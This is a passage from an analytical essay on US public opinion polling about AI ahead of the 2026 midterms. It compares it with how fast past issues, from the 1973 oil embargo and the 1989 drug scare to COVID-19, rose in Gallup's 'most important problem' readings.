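Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks before the congressional elections of November 3, 2026. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) collects results from AP-NORC, Gallup and Quinnipiac University. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll. The table shows these results alongside those from Gallup's open question.

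| Poll | Who answered | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Adults | To name the country's most important problem | 1% named computers or technology |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | Which issues were among the most important in their vote | 35% included AI |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Registered voters | How important data center construction was to their vote | 30% said extremely important |
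| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Whether they supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed its development | 86% supported them |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Whether they supported building an AI data center in their community | 72% opposed it, 21% supported it |
| Pew, September 28–October 4 | 3,917 registered voters | How they felt about elected officials who support data centers in their area | 61% disliked this, 8% liked it |

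These figures, collected within a few weeks of each other, range from 1% to 86%, and all of them could be accurate. The 86% measures support for a policy, and people can support a policy without thinking the subject is urgent. The 35% measures importance, but respondents could include as many issues as they liked. On the same question, the economy got 85% and the cost of living 84%.

AP-NORC and Gallup interviewed people in the same weeks, so their results can be compared more closely. In AP-NORC's poll, healthcare got 69% and the war with Iran 64%, about twice AI's share. On Gallup's open question, healthcare got 5%, the war 4% and technology 1%. AI trailed proportionally further behind when people had to name issues themselves. This may be because AI is seldom the first concern even of people who care about it, or because Gallup counts some answers about AI under other headings.

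A question like AP-NORC's greatly overstates how many people put AI first, but it may be better for detecting change. The poll had a margin of error of ±3.9 points, so a second poll like it could detect a rise from 35% to 41%, an increase of about a sixth. On Gallup's question, a result of 1% would have to triple in a month to rule out chance as a plausible explanation. This may be why Blue Rose found AI growing in importance over a year when Gallup's category was flat, although the firm published too little about its method to be sure.

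Concern about AI also seems less partisan so far than concern about climate change. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes worries shared across parties. In Blue Rose's loaded question about workers and technology companies, 67% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 50% of Donald Trump's chose the workers, a gap of 17 points. Trump's voters still preferred the workers by two to one. On climate change, the gap between Democrats and Republicans who worry a great deal is more than 60 points. The gap on AI may grow, since the partisan gaps on terrorism and COVID-19 were also small at first.

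### Data centers

Data centers are the part of AI that people are most likely to live near. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". In Quinnipiac's poll, opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by more than three to one.

A party gap has already opened over data centers. Kiley and colleagues found that 75% of Democratic voters disliked officials who support building them in their area, compared with 44% of Republican voters. Another 14% of Republicans liked such officials, and the rest had no strong view.

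Opposition to data centers is poor evidence of fear of AI, however. People may object to noise, the use of farmland or water, or higher power bills, and these objections apply equally to data centers that are not used for AI. Power bills are a plausible reason in 2026, because Pew found growing concern about gas and energy prices, and EconoTimes reports a government forecast that commercial electricity demand, which includes data centers, will rise 2.8% in 2027. Supporters of data centers could reply that the war with Iran also raised energy prices, so people may blame data centers for costs with another cause. The polls do not show how much of the opposition comes from each reason.

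Local opposition can be strong without showing up in national polls. The Shoreham nuclear plant never sold any power because one county refused to plan for an evacuation. Data centers also depend on particular places for land, permits and electricity. Elected officials have reason to pay attention when 61% of voters dislike a position and 8% like it. In November, Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

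### Answers that Gallup may have counted elsewhere

Gallup may count answers about lost jobs under employment, and some other worries caused by AI are unlikely to be counted under technology. A parent might say that chatbots are harming children, and a retired person might complain about an electricity bill without knowing that a data center contributed to it.

Gallup's July 2026 tables allow a rough upper limit on this undercount, because they give the number of mentions in each category as well as the percentages.

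| Category | Weighted mentions among 1,200 people | Worry about AI that might be in it |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of computers/technology | 3 | AI in general, or loss of control over it |
| Unemployment/Jobs | 10 | AI replacing workers |
| National security | 10 | Cyberattacks, or AI weapons |
| Children's needs | 4 | Chatbots and young users |
| Energy/Lack of energy sources | none | Power for data centers |

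The mentions add up to 27, or a little over 2% of respondents. That would be the share naming AI if all of these answers had been about AI and nobody had given two of them. The real share must have been lower, because people also lose jobs to recessions and foreign competition, and national security includes ordinary military threats. The July share was therefore probably above 0.25% and almost certainly below 2%.

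Concern about AI could also be counted under much larger categories. In July, the high cost of living had 135 mentions, government and poor leadership had 331, and a miscellaneous group had 46. A person who blames the government for failing to control AI might be among the 331. Blue Rose argues that voters experience the cost-of-living crisis and the rise of AI as "one unified threat". If that is right, people would express much of their worry about AI as complaints about prices.

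The war with Iran explains the timing of those complaints much better than AI does. Mentions of the cost of living rose from 8% in February 2026 to 15% in May, then fell to 11% in July. Over the same months, mentions of fuel prices rose from under 0.5% to 4%, then fell to 2%. AI may still account for a small, steady part of the total, but ITIF suggests it is also easy to overstate AI's role, because asking about both subjects together can make ordinary anger about inflation look like anger about AI.

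Concern about AI is more likely to appear in answers about jobs, because replacing workers is the harm that people most often connect with AI. In April 2026, 63% of Americans told Gallup that it was a bad time to find a quality job, up from 45% in January 2025. That question does not mention AI, so we cannot tell how much of the pessimism AI caused. Despite the pessimism, the share naming unemployment or jobs as the top problem stayed between 1% and 3% from October 2025 to July 2026, without any trend. If fear of losing work to AI had been leading people to name jobs, that share should have risen.

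The two errors differ greatly in size. Moving every doubtful answer in July into the technology category would raise the reading by two points, while asking about AI by name, as AP-NORC did, raises it by 34 points. Gallup's figure, adjusted up slightly for the undercount, is therefore a better basis for estimating how many Americans put AI first than 35% adjusted down.

The undercount could grow, though, if AI led to mass layoffs, because many people would name "jobs" or "the economy" even if they blamed AI. During the 2008 financial crisis, Americans named the economy far more often than banks or mortgages, which had caused the crisis. The technology category might therefore rise by only a few points even while AI was shaping the public's priorities more than anything else.

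## What came before the fast rises

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 moved Gallup's technology category by a point at most, while other events have raised the share of respondents naming an issue from almost none to nearly half within weeks. Some political scientists attribute the difference to a natural cycle in public attention, and others to the kind of event or the amount of news coverage. Two fast rises in concern outside technology, over the oil shortage of 1973–74 and during the American drug scare of the late 1980s, help test these explanations.

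### Downs's cycle of attention

In a 1972 essay on the environment, Anthony Downs argued that most public "crises" reflect changes in the public's interest more than changes in real conditions. Simonpoli's (2023) student guide to the essay describes the five stages of what Downs called the issue-attention cycle. The history of pollution as a public issue fits these stages fairly well.

| Stage | What happens | Pollution |
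|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | A bad condition exists, but few people notice except those it harms | A river fire in Cleveland in 1952 draws little attention |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | The public takes fright and expects a quick solution | The oil spill and river fire of 1969, then Earth Day in 1970 |
| Realizing the costs | People learn that a solution would demand money and sacrifice from many of them | New rules add to the price of cars and factory goods |
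| Gradual decline | People get discouraged, feel threatened or lose interest, and a newer issue competes for attention | The cost of living and unemployment lead by 1977 |
| Post-problem | Interest returns in short bursts | A second wave around 1989 |

Downs expected these stages only for problems that hurt a minority far more than everyone else, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. COVID-19 lacked the first feature, since it changed almost everyone's life, and terrorism lacked the second. Both still faded from Gallup's table, so problems seem to fade in more cases than his explanation covers.

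*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on the American government. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by subject. Almost every subject had one clear peak decade. For several subjects that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before, which supports Downs's claim that a problem keeps more attention afterwards than it had at the start. The figure is probably too high, because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. Federal activity on the environment peaked in the last decade they studied, so they could not test the claim on Downs's own example.

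They also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question in 79 polls. For seven of the twelve subjects, government activity and public mentions peaked in the same decade, and for four more the government peaked one decade later. If the peaks had fallen at random across five decades, only two or three pairs would have matched by decade. Over the long run, government activity goes along with public priorities. But decade averages cannot show whether an issue rises and falls within a year, which is the kind of cycle that matters here.

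The shape of the trend in attention to global warming depends on the measure. *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, from the National Association of Science Writers, describes a study by the communication researcher Craig Trumbo, who tracked news coverage and the responses of several audiences from 1981 to 1992. Plotted together, his seven series peaked in 1989 and 1990 and then declined, much as Downs would predict. But the share of Americans who told Gallup that they worried a great deal about warming was 35% in both 1989 and 1991.

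AIDS is harder to explain with the model because coverage kept growing for years. Rogers and colleagues began their study by asking how a problem could stay important in the media for so long when critics "almost universally" said that the media have a short attention span.

A rise begins in the second stage of the cycle, when a dramatic event alarms the public, but Downs did not explain why some dramatic events do this and most do not.

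### Which events matter

John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis or disaster seldom puts a subject on the government's agenda by itself. It usually has to reinforce an existing worry or be followed by similar events. The Cleveland river fire of 1969, which became famous when a worse one in 1952 had not, fits this argument well. The attacks of September 2001 do not fit, at least as far as the public is concerned. Nobody in Gallup's previous poll had named terrorism, so a large enough event apparently does not need an existing worry to build on.

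Thomas Birkland defined trigger events more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as officials do. The last condition matters because it leaves officials and industries no time to prepare their own account of what happened.

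The 2001 attacks, the accident at Three Mile Island and the Santa Barbara oil spill meet all of Birkland's conditions. AIDS meets few of them, because it spread over years and doctors and health officials knew about it long before most of the public did. COVID-19 was not a single sudden event either, but it became almost as high a public priority as terrorism had. Birkland's conditions therefore describe one common way for a risk to rise fast, but diseases and slow shortages can also become priorities quickly in other ways.

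Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that an event's effect depends heavily on whether an organized group is ready to use it. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for new policies after each earthquake, but there was much less of one for hurricanes. This helps explain why Fukushima changed policy in Germany, which had a strong antinuclear party, but not in France. Birkland measured attention in Congress, though, and a group that can get a hearing in Congress may not be able to get the public to name its issue in polls.

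Having an organized group was not enough to make genetically modified food a public priority in the United States. In September 2000, campaigners announced that they had found StarLink, a modified corn, in taco shells sold in shops. Regulators had approved it only for animal feed because it might cause allergies in people. The maker recalled the shells. The campaigners had a sudden event, an official mistake and a familiar product, but Gallup's tables for 2001 still did not list modified food. Nisbet (2006), a study of 25 years of news coverage of plant biotechnology, lists some of the things that decide how prominent such an issue becomes, including competition from other issues and whether journalists can make a story out of it. StarLink had to compete with a presidential election that ended in a month-long dispute over the result.

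### How much coverage it takes

In *The Threshold of Public Attention* (1990), the political scientist W. Russell Neuman compared news coverage with public opinion on ten issues from the 1960s to the 1980s. He found that the effect of extra coverage depended on how much there already was. The first stories about an unfamiliar issue lead almost nobody to name it in polls. Past a certain level of coverage, each extra story leads many more people to name it, and the increase slows once most of the people who might name it already do. The number of people naming an issue follows an S-shaped curve as coverage grows.

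The usual formula for an S-shaped curve is M = C / (1 + e^(−(x − x₀)/s)). M is the share of people naming the issue, x is the number of stories a month, C is the highest share the issue can reach, and x₀ is the number of stories at which M is half of C. A larger s makes the rise more gradual. With invented values of 40% for C, 100 stories for x₀ and 15 for s, an increase from 50 to 70 stories a month raises M from 1.4% to 4.8%. An increase from 90 to 110 raises it from 14% to 26%, and one from 140 to 160 raises it only from 37% to 39%.

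Neuman found that the public's response to news coverage differed from issue to issue, so no single number of stories marks the threshold for all of them. This makes low poll numbers hard to interpret, because an issue at 1% may be far below its threshold or just short of it.

AIDS gives some support to the idea that a jump in media coverage can raise public concern. Coverage was already heavy from July 1985 to January 1987, yet the share of Americans calling AIDS the top health problem barely changed. Coverage then rose by half, and by April 1987 the share had doubled. Compulsory blood testing was also a new and frightening subject that spring, so the extra coverage may not fully explain the increase.

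*The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) cites a German study of television news that found similar curves. For some topics, an extra story mattered more when coverage was already heavy.

Walgrave and colleagues studied whether politicians respond in the same way. They used an earlier definition of a "media storm" by Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave, which requires attention to a subject to grow by at least 150% within a week, take up at least a fifth of the front page, and last at least a week. The front page of the *New York Times* had 112 storms between 1996 and 2006, 61 of them about events in the United States. The researchers then compared coverage of sixteen domestic subjects with each subject's share of congressional hearings.

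When a subject's share of front-page stories rose by one percentage point, its share of congressional hearings rose by 0.26 points if there had been no recent media storm, and by 0.39 points if one of the previous three months had been a storm month. The researchers concluded that a media storm makes Congress more sensitive to the news.

The study's own estimates imply a smaller effect than that suggests. The same model also subtracts 2.4 points for each storm month, and the steeper response makes up for this only if the subject averages more than about 18% of the front page over three months. Below that level, the same amount of coverage led to fewer hearings when it came in a burst than when it came steadily. Few subjects average that much, since the mean was about 3%. There were few storms, and the two measures of coverage overlap heavily, so neither estimate is very precise.

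Public opinion had no clear effect on hearings. A ten-point rise in the share of Americans naming a subject went with a rise of about 0.2 points in its share of hearings the next month, which is indistinguishable from zero. A ten-point rise in news coverage went with a rise of 4.4 points. This comparison may understate the public's influence, because news coverage can affect hearings by first changing what people name. But the result fits the ozone and AIDS cases, in which Congress acted on subjects that hardly anyone put first.

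### The oil embargo

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States, which was supplying weapons to Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The world price of oil roughly quadrupled by January. American drivers waited in long lines for gasoline, many filling stations closed on Sundays, and some states let people buy fuel only on alternate days, based on their license plates. President Richard Nixon went on television to ask the public to save energy, and Congress lowered the national speed limit to 55 miles an hour.

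In January 1974, nearly half of Gallup's respondents named the energy shortage as the country's most important problem. Terrorism in 2001 and COVID-19 in 2020 reached about the same level after many people had died. The oil embargo killed nobody, but it affected almost every household with a car, week after week, and people could see the shortage at the pump.

The producers ended the embargo in March, and inflation soon replaced energy at the top of the table. Public attention to the embargo fell mainly because the shortage eased, rather than because people got bored. For this reason, Peters and Hogwood treat energy crises and wars as exceptions to Downs's cycle.

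Even so, people may have learned how serious the shortage was partly from the news. In a 1985 article, Roy Behr and Shanto Iyengar tried to separate the effect of news from that of real conditions on public concern about energy, inflation and unemployment in the years after the embargo. They found that television coverage partly followed conditions, such as prices. After they allowed for this, coverage still raised concern about energy and inflation, and stories that led the broadcast had the most effect. Concern about unemployment followed the unemployment figures. The inflation result suggests that news can raise concern even about problems people see for themselves, since they see prices rise when they buy groceries.

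Experiments make it easier to tell cause from effect. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder showed small groups of residents of New Haven, Connecticut, a week of newscasts to which they had secretly added stories about one problem. People who saw extra stories about weak defenses or pollution came to rate that problem as more important. Extra stories about inflation had no such effect, most likely because people already rated it near the top of the scale. The experiments show that news alone can raise a problem's rating. However, the ratings measured concern, and the groups were too small to show how many people would go on to put pollution first.

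### The drug scares of 1986 and 1989

The rise in concern about drugs in 1986 best supports the view that leaders and the media can make an issue a priority by themselves. Crack, a cheap, smokable form of cocaine, had spread through several American cities by the mid-1980s. In June 1986 the basketball star Len Bias died of a cocaine overdose two days after a professional team drafted him, and newspapers and television covered drugs heavily all summer. In polls by the *New York Times* and CBS News, the share of respondents naming drugs as the top problem rose from about 2% that April to about 13% by the end of the summer.

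The 1989 rise was much larger. In a speech from the Oval Office on September 5, President George H. W. Bush called drugs the "gravest domestic threat facing our nation today". The table combines readings from several pollsters, so small differences between neighboring rows mean little.

| Poll | Named drugs | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post/ABC News, January 1989 | 19% | The month Bush took office |
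| Gallup, May 1989 | 27% | |
| Washington Post/ABC News, August 1989 | 44% | Before the speech |
| Gallup, September 7–10, 1989 | 63% | Two days after the speech |
| New York Times/CBS News, September 1989 | 64% | |
| Gallup, November 1989 | 38% | |
| Gallup, July 1990 | 18% | |
| New York Times/CBS News, about September 1990 | 10% | A month after Iraq invaded Kuwait |
| Gallup, March 1991 | 11% | Just after the Gulf War |
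| Gallup, January 1997 | 17% | |
| Gallup, June 2004 | 1% | |

Much of the rise came before Bush spoke, according to the January and August figures in the Los Angeles Times' *4 of 10 in Poll Rate Drugs Worst Problem*. Pew Research Center (1989) reported the 63%, a share it had otherwise seen only in wars and economic disasters. It also found that 39% of the public had watched some of the speech and 14% all of it.

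The speech's direct effect was probably limited. If viewers were as likely as anyone else to have named drugs in August, about 22% of the public watched without already putting drugs first. Nearly nine in ten of those viewers would have had to change their answer to produce the 19-point rise. News coverage must have caused much of the rise, and the speech was only part of the news. The Colombian government had begun a crackdown on traffickers after a wave of assassinations, and 34% of Americans were following that story very closely.

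Close attention to the news does not explain the rise either. In the same series of surveys, 40% followed Bush's drug plan very closely. More people had followed the Alaska oil spill (52%), the Chernobyl accident (46%) and the hot summer of 1988 and its reports of the greenhouse effect (42%), yet none of these came close to 63% on the open question. People follow an accident as a news story, but the president was telling them that drugs were the nation's main problem, which is close to what Gallup asks.

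Drug use was probably falling at the time. Reason's *Reality Check* (1990) cites the government's household survey, which found that marijuana use had declined since 1979 and cocaine use since 1982. The magazine, which opposed the war on drugs, argued that months of official warnings had persuaded people that drugs were a great problem until they moved on to other things. President Bush held up a bag of crack and said that agents had bought it across the street from the White House, but according to the Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns against strict drug laws, agents had lured the seller there so that the president could say so.

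A fall in the number of users does not prove that the drug problem was easing. Crack brought violent street markets to particular neighborhoods, and the national murder rate was rising. In the August poll, nearly seven in ten Black respondents named drugs, compared with 44% of all respondents. Black Americans were more likely to live where crack was doing the most damage, so their answers probably reflected what they saw around them. The case therefore shows that leaders and the media can greatly enlarge a real concern within weeks, but it is weaker evidence that they can create one from nothing.

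Most of the fall in the share of people naming drugs probably came from the end of the heavy coverage. Conditions may also have improved a little. Mentions of cocaine by emergency-room patients fell by 27% between the third quarter of 1989 and the first quarter of 1990, although the hospitals that reported them were not a random sample. The share naming drugs was already down to 18% in July 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the Gulf crisis, which *Reason* credited with diverting attention from drugs, could explain only the later part of the fall.

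Afterwards the issue followed Downs's last stage fairly closely. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the figure for drugs stayed at 5% or more from 1991 to 2001, with a second rise to 17% in 1997, and did not return to its 1985 level of 2% until 2003.

### Six antecedents compared

The table compares twelve cases on six factors that the explanations above treat as important. The first five cases rose above 20% on the open question. Cuba's figure is a share of answers, so it would be higher as a share of people.

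| Case and peak | Deaths at home | Daily life disrupted | Visible event | Sustained lead coverage | Presidential attention | Simple image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1989 (64%) | Yes | In some places | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorism, 2001 (46%) | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oil embargo, 1974 (nearly half) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19, 2020 (45%) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
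| Cuba, 1962 (31%) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race relations, 2020 (19%) | Yes | In some places | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorism, 2015 (16%) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drugs, 1986 (about 13%) | Yes | In some places | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gun violence, 1999 (10%) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ebola, 2014 (5%) | One | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIDS, 1992 (3%) | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Little until 1987 | Partly |
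| Climate change, since 2002 (2%) | Few that people link to it | No | Partly | No | At times | No |

Sustained lead coverage and presidential attention were the only factors present in all five rises above 20%. Both were also present in five of the seven cases that stayed below 20%, so they seem necessary but not sufficient for a fast rise. Race relations, at 19%, could easily have passed 20%, and some of the entries are judgment calls.

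Presidential attention is hard to treat as a cause of public concern because presidents speak about what the public already cares about, as Bush did when 44% were already naming drugs as the top problem. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, found that popular presidents tended to shift Americans' views on policy while unpopular ones did not, so Bush, who was popular in 1989, may have had some influence. But they measured which policies people wanted, and a president may find it easier or harder to change which problems people put first.

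Disruption of daily life looks like the strongest predictor of a high peak. In the two cases where it was nationwide and lasted for weeks, nearly half the public named the problem, and none of the seven lower cases had comparable disruption. The financial crisis of 2008, when economic problems reached 86%, also fits. Cuba and drugs passed 20% without such disruption, but in both cases the president was warning of a danger that most Americans already believed in. Deaths matter less than one might expect. AIDS killed far more Americans than the September 11 attacks did, but it peaked at 3%.

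The columns also don't show differences of scale. Terrorism in 2015 had nearly every antecedent that it had in 2001, and President Barack Obama spoke from the Oval Office four days after the San Bernardino attack. But that attack killed 14 people, and most of the rise was among Republicans. Agreement between the parties may be a seventh antecedent, because the sharpest rises in 2001 and early 2020 came when the parties hardly differed. But agreement may also reduce an issue's news coverage. Danny Hayes, a political scientist quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), argues that journalists find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus. If he is right, disagreement between the parties helps keep an issue in the news but limits how many people will name it.

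Media storms give a better idea of how rarely heavy coverage leads to a fast rise, because researchers counted every storm, whether or not public opinion moved. The *New York Times* had 61 storms about events on American soil in eleven years. Of the technologies, diseases and security threats that were new to Gallup's table in those years, only terrorism is known to have passed 20%.

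## How fast and how high: the cases side by side

In the spring of 2010, a technological accident briefly became one of the problems Americans named most often in Gallup's polls. An oil rig working for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in late April, killing eleven workers, and the well below it leaked for almost three months. The share of Americans naming the spill as the most important problem rose from 1% in early May to 18% on June 11–13. Gallup's *In U.S., Economy, Oil Spill Rank as Most Important Problems* (2010) lists this among the largest one-month changes since monthly polling began in 2001, behind only the 46-point change for terrorism. Gallup classified the answers under "natural disaster response and relief", so they don't appear in its technology category.

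By July 8–11 the share had more than halved, to 7%, according to Gallup's *Economy Dominates as Nation's Most Important Problem* (2010), although engineers did not stop the leak until July 15. Gallup suggested that concern fell because the spill was no longer new or because people had become more confident that someone would fix it.

### The readings

The table compares the spill with the other cases. The start is the last reading before the rise, and "none" means the issue had no mentions or no category yet. Time to half ends at the first poll at or below half the peak. A range means the polls were too far apart for a more exact figure.

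| Case | Start | Peak | Months from start to peak | Months to half | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | 2% | 31% | 3 | 4 to 10 | Open, share of answers |
| Energy shortage, 1974 | not known | nearly half | about 3 after the embargo began | not known | Open |
| Drugs, 1989 | 2% (January 1985) | 63% | 56 | 2 to 10 | Open |
| AIDS, 1992 | none (October 1982) | 3% | 113 | at most 50 | Open |
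| Gun violence, 1999 | not known | 10% | 1 after the Columbine shooting | at most 8 | Open |
| Terrorism, 2001 | none | 46% | 1 | 3 | Open |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | none | 13% | 1 | not known | Open |
| Economic problems, 2009 | 16% | 86% | 19 | 65 | Open, net |
| Gulf oil spill, 2010 | 1% | 18% | 1 | 1 | Open |
| Ebola, 2014 | none | 5% | 1 | 1 | Open |
| Terrorism, 2015 | 3% | 16% | 1 | 1 to 6 | Open |
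| COVID-19, 2020 | none | 45% | 2 | 2, then rebounds | Open |
| Race relations, 2020 | 4% | 19% | 1 | about 2 | Open |
| War with Iran, 2026 | under 0.5% | 8% | 2 | 2 | Open |
| Environment, since 2002 | 2% | 2% | no rise | no rise | Open |
| Computers and technology, since 2001 | under 0.5% | 1% | no rise | no rise | Open |
| Pollution, 1970 | 17% | 53% | about 60 | not known | List of ten, three choices |
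| Mad cow disease (BSE), Britain, 1996 | not known | 8% | not known | 1 | Open, plus a follow-up |
| GM food, Britain, 1999 | not known | 1% | not known | not known | Open, plus a follow-up |
| Climate, Britain, 2021 | 16% | 40% | 4 | at most 20 | Open, plus a follow-up |
| COVID-19, Britain, 2020 | not known | 85% | not known | more than 2 | Open, plus a follow-up |

Nuclear war has only scattered readings, such as the 23% for war and international tension in April 1987. The ozone layer, reactor accidents and the Year 2000 bug have none.

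The two rows for COVID-19 show how much the survey question matters. Ipsos found that 85% of people in Britain named the virus in April 2020 and 72% in June, while the American figures were 45% and 20%. The countries had different epidemics, but the British totals also include people's further answers, so someone who had begun to put the economy first could still mention the virus second and be counted. Including further answers makes a big issue look bigger and seem to last longer.

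### Points per month and log-odds per month

Points per month describe a past rise reasonably well, but they are a poor way to compare it with one that starts near zero. COVID-19 rose from 13% in early March 2020 to 45% in early April, or 32 points in a month. Subtracting another 32 points gives −19% for February, which is impossible. At the same speed, a risk that starts at 1% would reach 33% after one month and 97% after three.

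Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the share of people naming an issue, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). For COVID-19, the odds rose from 0.149 to 0.818, or 5.5 times, and the log-odds rose by 1.70, from −1.90 to −0.20. Going back a month at that speed gives 2.7% in February, which is at least possible. At the same speed, a risk starting at 1% would reach about 5% after one month, 23% after two and 62% after three. Early growth is slow in percentage points because a small group has to multiply several times before it becomes a large one.

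Log-odds are undefined at 0% and change quickly just above it, where polls are least exact. The speeds below use 0.25% wherever the starting figure was "none" or "under 0.5%". With a starting figure of 0.5%, the speed for terrorism in 2001 would be 5.1 a month, and with 0.05% it would be 7.4. The assumption also matters for COVID-19, because Gallup had no figure for the virus before March 2020 (UPI, 2020).

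| Case | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, 2001 | 46 | 5.8 |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 13 | 4.1 |
| Gulf oil spill, 2010 | 17 | 3.1 |
| Ebola, 2014 | 5 | 3.0 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 22 | 2.9 |
| Terrorism, 2015 | 13 | 1.8 |
| War with Iran, 2026 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Race relations, 2020 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Cuba, 1962 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Economic problems, 2009 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Drugs, 1989 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
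| AIDS, 1992 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Measured in percentage points, COVID-19 rose more than four times as fast as Ebola. In log-odds they rose at the same speed, but Ebola stopped rising at 5%. Hurricane Katrina and the oil spill rose faster than COVID-19 in log-odds and stopped at 13% and 18%. The speed of a rise from near zero is therefore a poor guide to how high it will go.

The choice of starting date matters even more for slow cases. Concern about drugs took 56 months to climb from its 1985 level, but from May 1989, when 27% named drugs, it gained 9 points, or 0.4 log-odds, a month. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster who quotes one should give its starting date.

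A constant speed is a simplification. If the virus stood at 0.25% in February 2020, its log-odds rose by 4.1 in the first month and only 1.7 in the second. Log-odds assume that an issue could reach 100%. If the ceiling is 50% instead, the measure becomes ln(p/(0.5 − p)), and the rises are 4.2 and 3.2, which are closer to constant. Three readings are too few to determine the height of a ceiling, but a ceiling would produce this kind of slowdown.

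Averaging these speeds into a typical one is not useful either, because the average would describe neither the quiet months nor the sudden jumps in an issue's importance. Camargo, John and colleagues (2021) note in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion and News Media* that most changes in an issue's importance are very small and a few are enormous. Political scientists call this pattern of long stability with sudden breaks punctuated equilibrium. *Stability and change in the public's policy agenda* (2022) uses the same framework to study yearly changes in nearly a million Americans' answers from 1939 to 2015.

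### How many passed 5%, 10% and 20%

A base rate must include the risks that stayed low as well as those that rose. Twelve dangers met the rule for widely feared risks: terrorism, COVID-19, nuclear war, Ebola, AIDS, climate change, BSE, GM food, the Year 2000 bug, online privacy, cyberattacks and social media harms to children. The Gulf oil spill is a thirteenth. It almost certainly meets the rule, since it would be strange if 18% volunteered it while fewer than a third said they were worried. Wars, drugs, guns and the economy are left out because they are problems of a different kind. Pollution, ozone depletion and reactor accidents would belong on the list, but they have no usable reading on the open-ended question.

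Five of the thirteen cases rose above 5%. Terrorism, COVID-19 and nuclear war passed 20%, the oil spill peaked between 10% and 20%, and BSE peaked between 5% and 10%. The figures are each case's highest reading, in Britain for the two food scares and in the United States for most cases.

The Jeffreys interval measures how uncertain such proportions are. If x of n cases passed a threshold, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. Adding ½ to each count reflects knowing almost nothing about the proportion beforehand. For the 4 of 13 cases that passed 10%, the parameters are 4.5 and 9.5, and the interval is 11% to 58%.

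| Reference class | Above 5% | Above 10% | Above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 dangers | 5 (16% to 65%) | 4 (11% to 58%) | 3 (7% to 50%) |
| 9 technology risks | 3 (10% to 65%) | 2 (5% to 54%) | 1 (1% to 41%) |
| 3 risks that killed more than 1,000 people at home | 2 (18% to 96%) | 2 (18% to 96%) | 2 (18% to 96%) |
| 10 risks that did not | 3 (9% to 61%) | 2 (4% to 50%) | 1 (1% to 38%) |

The technology class leaves out terrorism and the three diseases caught from other people. Of its nine members, only nuclear war passed 20%, and only if answers about war in general are counted. The mass-death class contains terrorism, COVID-19 and AIDS. Two of these three passed 20%, compared with one of the other ten cases. That difference looks large and fits the idea that deaths at home matter, but the intervals overlap, and with only three mass-death cases the data rule out almost nothing.

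Several judgments could change the counts by one. Climate change is grouped with the risks without mass deaths because few people link deaths to it. In Britain 21% named the environment first in November 2021, so counting climate change there would add a case to every column for technology risks. BSE passed 5% only because MORI also counts people's further answers, and 3% named it first. Online privacy, cyberattacks and social media mostly share one Gallup category, so they are not fully independent cases. Treating them as one would raise the share of technology risks that reached 10% from two in nine to two in seven.

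The true uncertainty is wider than the table shows, because the intervals also treat the thirteen cases as a fair sample of the risks that could have become priorities, which they are not. A forecaster can reasonably say that a widely feared technology risk passes 10% less than half the time, but the record does not support a much more exact estimate.

### What sets the ceiling

Among these dangers, the highest peak was 46% for an attack, 45% for a disease and 18% for an industrial accident. One explanation for such ceilings is that people have limited time and can hold only so much in mind, so issues compete for their attention. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) calls this a zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, the process by which news coverage affects what the public considers important. Under this theory, an issue gains a place on the public's agenda only by displacing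 another. Zhu cites studies in which respondents who could name as many issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average.

His model turns this into two flows. Leaving out the sums over several competitors, it is

ΔP = b·M·Q − c·N·P

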